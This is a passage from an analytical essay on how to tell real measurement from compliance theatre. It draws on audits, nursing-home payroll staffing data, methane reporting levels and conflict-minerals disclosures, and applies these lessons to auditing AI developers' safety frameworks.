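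The equivalent of the second readings in Gujarat would be for a separate team to pick some of a company's reported tests at random and repeat them without warning. This would be easy for automated benchmarks but much harder for the eight-week biology trial. A regulator who relied on repeat tests might therefore come to favour benchmarks, even where she would learn more from a trial.

Repeating a test also confirms only the number. Although a second measurement of a chimney's dust gives a better idea of how much dust people breathe, retesting a model's dishonesty rate leaves open whether that rate has anything to do with loss of control. An audit can make a manufactured measure more accurate without improving its construct validity, and readers may take the auditor's signature to mean that somebody has checked both.

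Payment is likely to be a problem too. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The Gujarat plants could choose among dozens of audit firms. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an auditor who specialised in these models might depend on two or three clients for most of her income. Losing one for being too strict would hurt her more than it would hurt an auditor with hundreds of possible customers.

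A central fund, financed by a levy on all large developers, would remove much of this pressure. Random assignment is harder when few auditors have the necessary skills, and each new one would need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. They also note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to lose, but recent American financial history suggests concern for reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

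Honest audits would also need to carry consequences. The worst polluters in Gujarat cleaned up because the board could shut them down. SB 53's fines are trivial for the richest developers. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost them much more, but only if the findings become public or reach somebody who can sue.

AI laws avoid part of New York City's mistake. Under SB 53, a company's revenue and the computing power it uses for training determine whether it needs a framework, so a large developer can't escape the requirement by describing its decisions differently. Outsiders may have to estimate the computing power, but they could easily recognise a missing framework from one of the biggest companies as a breach.

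A company can have the same discretion inside the framework, because it writes the conditions that trigger its own safeguards. OpenAI said that one such condition did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, much as 23 employers told Wright and colleagues that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. An auditor who had to accept the company's interpretation would have found no breach.

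## How to tell measurement progress from compliance theatre, and how to reward it

Five questions about a new measure help in judging whether it tracks anything people care about. They are more useful than an auditor's signature or the organisation's motives, neither of which can show this.

### Five checks for a new measure

**Does the new measure agree with independent evidence of the quality?** If a hospital's measure of hand hygiene is real, infection rates should fall as the score rises. There is no particular reason to expect this of a policy written to fill a blank. But agreement can mislead if both figures come from the hospital's own records, or if both reflect something else, such as how rich the hospital is. If the two disagree, the older evidence may be wrong.

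**How hard is it to score well without having the quality?** If faking the quality is easier than achieving it, organisations that lack it will be tempted to fake it. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. But the designers may overlook some tricks, and a trick that is hard today may be easy next year. The difficulty of scoring well is also a poor sign if honest organisations face it too.

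**Does any organisation ever score badly?** If they all score well, either they are all good or the measure can't detect the bad ones. This check fails when quality really is high everywhere. It also fails when the scorer grades on a curve, because somebody then comes last however poor the measure is.

**Has a result changed a decision?** People who want to know something usually act on the answer, while a number produced for display can sit unused in a report for years. This test can mislead, because a good measurement may confirm the existing plan, and people also act on bad numbers. For example, patients walked out of Florida hospitals because of grades that partly reflected an unanswered survey.

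**Is the measure revised when shown to be wrong?** Manheim suggests setting a review date in advance, along with events that would trigger an earlier review. But a revision can also reduce accountability. xAI changed how it scored its dishonesty test, and nobody can now compare the new results with the old. It helps to ask whether the organisations with bad scores wanted the change.

### Nursing-home staffing before and after payroll records

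American nursing homes are an unusually good test of these checks because the government replaced a weak measure with a better one and published both. CMS, the federal agency that supplies Leapfrog's infection data, launched a website comparing nursing homes in 1998 and added star ratings in 2008, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*. Staffing has its own star rating, which affects a home's overall rating.

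For the first decade of the star ratings, nursing homes reported their own staffing. About once a year, each home gave figures for the two weeks before an inspection, and nobody verified them. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* explains that homes could sometimes guess when inspectors were coming and bring in extra staff. A home could therefore earn a good rating by paying for more nurses for about two weeks a year, or by overstating its staffing.

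The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required CMS to collect payroll data instead, but reporting became compulsory only in November 2016, according to *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing* (2021), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Homes now report each employee's hours for every day of the quarter. CMS announced in *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Staffing Measures* (2018) that the star ratings would use these records from April 2018.

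Staffing was lower under the new method at seven in ten homes, and the average fall was 12%. McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports similar results from researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt, who found that 70% of the 15,399 homes they studied had claimed more staff than their payroll showed, and that the gap was widest at for-profit homes.

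A trade association objected that this was like comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The objection has some merit, because the two methods cover different periods and count some hours differently. The 12% probably combines false reports, real staff who were there only for the inspection, and changes in definition. But even an accurate figure for the two best-staffed weeks is misleading for a resident who lives in the home all year.

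The daily records also showed problems that the old reports could not have. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes had at least one day with no registered nurse. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found total staffing about 17% lower at weekends.

On the first check, Williams and colleagues found that payroll staffing was higher at homes with better inspection and quality ratings. The inspections are the stronger evidence, because inspectors visit in person, while homes supply some of the quality data themselves. Better-funded homes may do well on all three measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra staff improved care.

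The new measure produced bad results, but the star ratings didn't fully reflect them. CMS rated homes against one another, so many kept their stars in April 2018 even though their recorded staffing had fallen. If every home's figure drops by 12%, the ranking stays the same. In July CMS added a fixed rule that gave one staffing star to any home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse, and to homes with missing or unverifiable data. KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns* reports that 1,387 of 15,616 homes fell to one staffing star. Roughly half of those homes also lost overall stars, but 79 still had five overall.

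The data also changed decisions. From January 2019, CMS gave state inspectors lists of homes with low weekend staffing so that inspectors could visit some of those homes at weekends. Over about the same period, the number of homes reporting four or more days a quarter without a registered nurse fell from 1,491 to 845. HHS OIG took these figures from CMS and did not verify the homes' data. Some homes may have hired nurses and others kept better records, but it is impossible to tell from the count how many did each.

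CMS has revised the measure several times, mostly in ways that low scorers would dislike. CMS (2019) cut the limit for days without a registered nurse from seven to four, and in July 2022 it added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating. CMS also added a way to link employees' old and new identification numbers, because employees sometimes got new numbers when a home changed its payroll company, which made them all appear to be new hires.

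### What homes can still get away with

In the year to March 2019, auditors checked an average of 390 nursing homes a quarter, enough to reach about a tenth of homes in a year. A home that failed had its staffing rating cut to one star. CMS also published hours for physical therapists, but nobody audited those hours. A home could go three days a quarter without a registered nurse and stay just within the limit.

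Averages also hide daily variation in staffing. Beechtree, a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, had four stars for staffing, although the number of residents per aide ranged from eight on its best day to 18 on its worst. One resident's husband counted the aides on every visit. One Sunday he found two for 40 residents, half as many as the official average suggested.

The turnover measure has a larger gap because it leaves out anyone who works less than 120 hours in their first 90 days, so a home that keeps losing new staff within weeks can appear stable. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, found that this rule excluded 45% of nursing hires by 2022–2023. When they counted everyone, only 30% of homes stayed in the same tenth of the turnover ranking.

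Petterson and colleagues don't show that homes hire short-term staff to improve their scores, and a shortage of nurses could explain much of this hiring. Both versions of the count had similar, modest links with residents' health, so the first check gives no reason to prefer either. The second check favours the fuller version, because a home would find it harder to score well on it by losing staff quickly.

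CMS has also stopped reweighting the rating when a home has no turnover figure. Since April 2024 it has given such homes the lowest score instead. AHCA/NCAL's *April 2024 Staffing Five-Star Projections Added to LTC Trend Tracker* (2024) gives the example of 5 points out of 50. The trade association expected about 10% of homes to lose at least one star.

This is the same kind of penalty that Leapfrog used, but it should produce much less filler. Nursing homes have to keep payroll records anyway, the law requires them to report, and auditors can check the reports against the records. The rule is still hard on a home that makes a mistake. CMS needs six consecutive quarters of data to calculate turnover, so one missed submission can leave a home's turnover figure blank for more than a year.

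### More credit for better evidence

An evidence discount needs a way to grade evidence, and the oil and gas industry has one for methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines. A company can estimate its leaks by multiplying the amount of equipment it has by a standard factor, or it can measure them. The UN Environment Programme launched the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0) in 2020 to move companies from estimating to measuring. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Leveling Up 2025* (2025) sets out the partnership's five reporting levels.

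| Level | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | One total for a site, a venture or a whole country |
| 2 | Totals for broad categories, such as flaring and leaks |
| 3 | An estimate for each type of source, using generic factors |
| 4 | An estimate for each type of source, using factors specific to it |
| 5 | Level 4 estimates reconciled with separate measurements of whole sites, for example from aircraft |

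OGMP 2.0 members have three years to bring the important sites they operate up to the required standard, and five years for sites that others operate. OGMP 2.0 had 163 member companies in October 2026, accounting for 43% of world oil and gas production. The share of world production at Level 5 was 7% in 2024, according to OGMP 2.0 (2026), and ABC Color's *Más de 160 empresas comunican un 69 % de emisiones de metano* (2026) reports that it has since reached 16%.

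The partnership's "Gold Standard" label covers about twice as much production as Level 5, because companies can earn it while some of their production is still below that level. A buyer who wants gas with measured emissions should therefore ask for Level 5 rather than the label.

Companies that reach Level 5 often find much more methane than they had estimated. EDF found that reported emissions per barrel are lower at Levels 3 and 4 than at Levels 1 and 2, then rise again at Level 5. When the American producer Devon began regular flights over all its sites, its reported emissions rose by 309%. Reported emissions at Cheniere, which exports liquefied gas, rose by 379%. Up to 58% of Cheniere's emissions came from places that ground crews could not inspect with their cameras.

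These results are good evidence of real measurement, but an investor who compares reported emissions will prefer a company that stopped at Level 4, which gives companies a reason to stop there. EDF advises investors to accept higher figures from companies moving to Level 5, and then to press for cuts.

A scorer could also build this into the rule. Suppose generic factors give a company an estimate of 1 unit of methane per barrel, but its true figure is 4. If the scorer uses whatever the company reports, measuring makes it look four times worse. If she instead assumes 5 for every company without site measurements, measuring improves its figure from 5 to 4. A company whose true figure is 8 would still have a reason not to measure. Raising the assumed value to 10 would remove that reason, but it would also penalise small producers who can't afford the flights.

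It is less clear whether the measurements have reduced emissions. Companies that stayed at Level 5 reported lower emissions per barrel in 2024. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull 'emergency brake' on warming* (2026) reports that the Australian producer Woodside traced 70% of one facility's methane to three turbines and could cut 700 tonnes a year by running them differently. But the International Energy Agency, which makes its own estimates, found no sign of a worldwide fall (*No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*). So little production is at Level 5 that an improvement among those companies could easily fail to show up in a worldwide total.

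Reported emissions at Level 5 sites are 10 to 20 times lower, relative to output, than estimates for the industry as a whole. Measurement may have helped reduce them, but companies with clean sites also have the most to gain from proving that their sites are clean. More than half of world production remains outside the partnership, including all production in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

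Companies can still make their results look better by changing what they count. Italy's Eni reported a 60% fall in emissions in 2024, but EDF calculates that the fall would have been 5% if Eni had kept counting sites it ran jointly with others. The change brought Eni into line with the partnership's rules, so it isn't evidence of cheating. The rules also require Level 5 only for the sites that produce 95% of a company's emissions. A company that picks those sites using poor early estimates could leave out a site that is leaking.

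Good evidence is expensive. Cheniere did 16 months of research before it reached Level 5, and Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, ran about 30 offshore measurement campaigns in 2024 and trained 50 to 100 people. The timetable gives smaller producers a few years to gather such evidence, but they still have to pay for it.

### A "not determined" answer that expires

If an organisation can't measure something yet, a scorer can let it say so for a limited time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies disclose to investors, tried this in 2012. A 2010 law required companies that need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for their products to investigate whether the minerals had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo or neighbouring countries. A company that investigated and still couldn't tell could call its products "DRC conflict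 undeterminable" for two years, or four if it was small. After that, it would have to describe those products as not found to be conflict-free.

This is fairer than an immediate zero, and it separates companies that have looked from those that haven't. But for two years the SEC excused companies that gave this answer from an independent audit, while companies that traced their minerals to the region and found them conflict-free had to pay for one. This weakened the incentive for companies to finish tracing their minerals, because it was cheaper not to.

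More than 1,300 companies filed in 2014, the first year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated from a sample that 67% could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, and found none that could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups. The share that could report whether their minerals came from the region rose from about 30% in 2014 to 49% in 2015, then only to 53% by 2017.

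These results don't show whether a deadline works, because this one stopped being binding before it arrived. In April 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring companies to describe their products as not found to be conflict-free violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then told companies that they didn't have to use any of the labels, and would need an audit only if they chose to call a product conflict-free. The second-year improvement may simply reflect practice, since suppliers had already answered the questions once.

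The SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on initial compliance. Small manufacturers had more time but little power to make distant suppliers answer. A company could also avoid the question by buying its minerals on another continent, and honest Congolese miners would then lose a customer because they couldn't prove where their ore had gone.

A rater who copies the idea should attach the deadline to the quality being measured, because a deadline for each product would let an AI company get a new deadline with every new model. The rater also has to decide what happens in the meantime. "Not determined" would have been an accurate answer about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI's framework would also have needed to specify whether the safeguards applied until the company had a better answer.

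### Ranges in place of single scores

A scorer can also publish the highest and lowest totals that the evidence allows. The earlier agent has scores of 80 and 60 on two dimensions and a blank on the third, all equally weighted, so its total could be anything from 46.7 to 80. A careful test that puts the third score between 55 and 65 narrows the total to between 65 and 68.3. A policy document that rules out only scores below 10 leaves the total between 50 and 80, so an agent gains very little by publishing filler.

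Thaddeus gave a range for Columbia's class sizes when he couldn't tell which classes counted. A range would also have suited the Florida hospitals. At least one fell from a C to an F when Leapfrog changed its rule for blanks, and a grade of "C to F" would have shown patients how much the result depended on that rule.

The range is easy to calculate but takes readers more work to interpret. A website that sorts hospitals needs a single number, and picking any one from the range amounts to using an older rule. Sorting by the lower end is the same as worst-case imputation. Sorting by the middle gives this agent 63.3, the same as assuming the missing score is 50, so the agent would still hide a true score of 20. Hospitals could also advertise the top of the range.

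An honest hospital that can't afford the test does better with a wide range than with a false F, though suspicious readers may still assume the worst. The score also depends on the rater's judgement of how much a policy document rules out, and a rater who sells licences to the hospitals she grades has a reason to be generous.

### Measurement that everyone pays for

Some measurements are worth making even though no single organisation would pay for them. Suppose a reliable test would cost 500 to develop and be worth 10 to each of 100 hospitals. No hospital would spend 500 to gain 10, but a levy of 5 each would pay for the test and leave them all better off.

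The UN's methane observatory works on a similar principle, though donors fund it instead of the industry. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) lists the donors as the European Commission, the governments of Germany, Australia, Japan and Canada, and several foundations. The observatory uses satellites to find large leaks and then alerts governments and companies. Satellites can detect these leaks even at companies that refuse to join OGMP 2.0, so they can fill gaps in the data that no voluntary scheme can.

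Finding a leak doesn't fix it. Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) reports more than 5,000 alerts by June. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that by November the alerts had led to action on 46 major sources. One source can trigger many alerts, so these numbers don't give a success rate. Thirteen countries were responding to at least 80% of their alerts, up from ten in June.

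Small producers benefit from shared measurement without buying their own equipment. The main drawback is that whoever pays can influence what gets measured, and Australia and Canada are themselves large gas exporters. Operators might also learn when satellites pass and schedule planned releases for other times. Satellite alerts miss small leaks, so companies still need their own surveys.

Shared funding would suit AI trials like the one with 153 novices, because the results matter to every developer and government. A public fund could pay to repeat the trial on a schedule, even when no company wanted to know the results.

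### Leaving a quality to expert judgement

A rater can also leave a quality out of the formula and ask people who understand that quality to judge it. Manheim calls such judgements soft metrics. Programmers who rate one another's work, for example, will notice fast but sloppy code that a count of finished tasks would reward. He also argues that waiting, or giving up on a metric, may be better than introducing a mediocre one too early. An organisation can still use the available figures to look for problems without tying rewards to those figures.

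People can game judgement too. Manheim mentions flattery, efforts to look productive, and backstabbing where one person's gain is another's loss. Ratings also take up time that the experts could spend on their own work.

Reputation is probably the hardest bias to remove. Most of the college leaders who rate other colleges for U.S. News have probably seen little of the teaching there. Experts also tend to know large organisations better, so a small hospital with excellent care may get a middling score from experts who have never heard of it. Wealthy hospitals can make themselves better known by inviting experts to visit.

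A rater can limit these problems by hiding names where possible and by publishing each judge's grade and the reasons for it. The AI Safety Index does not publish each judge's grade. Judges should also be free to say they don't know. When one does, the rater again has to choose how to score a blank.
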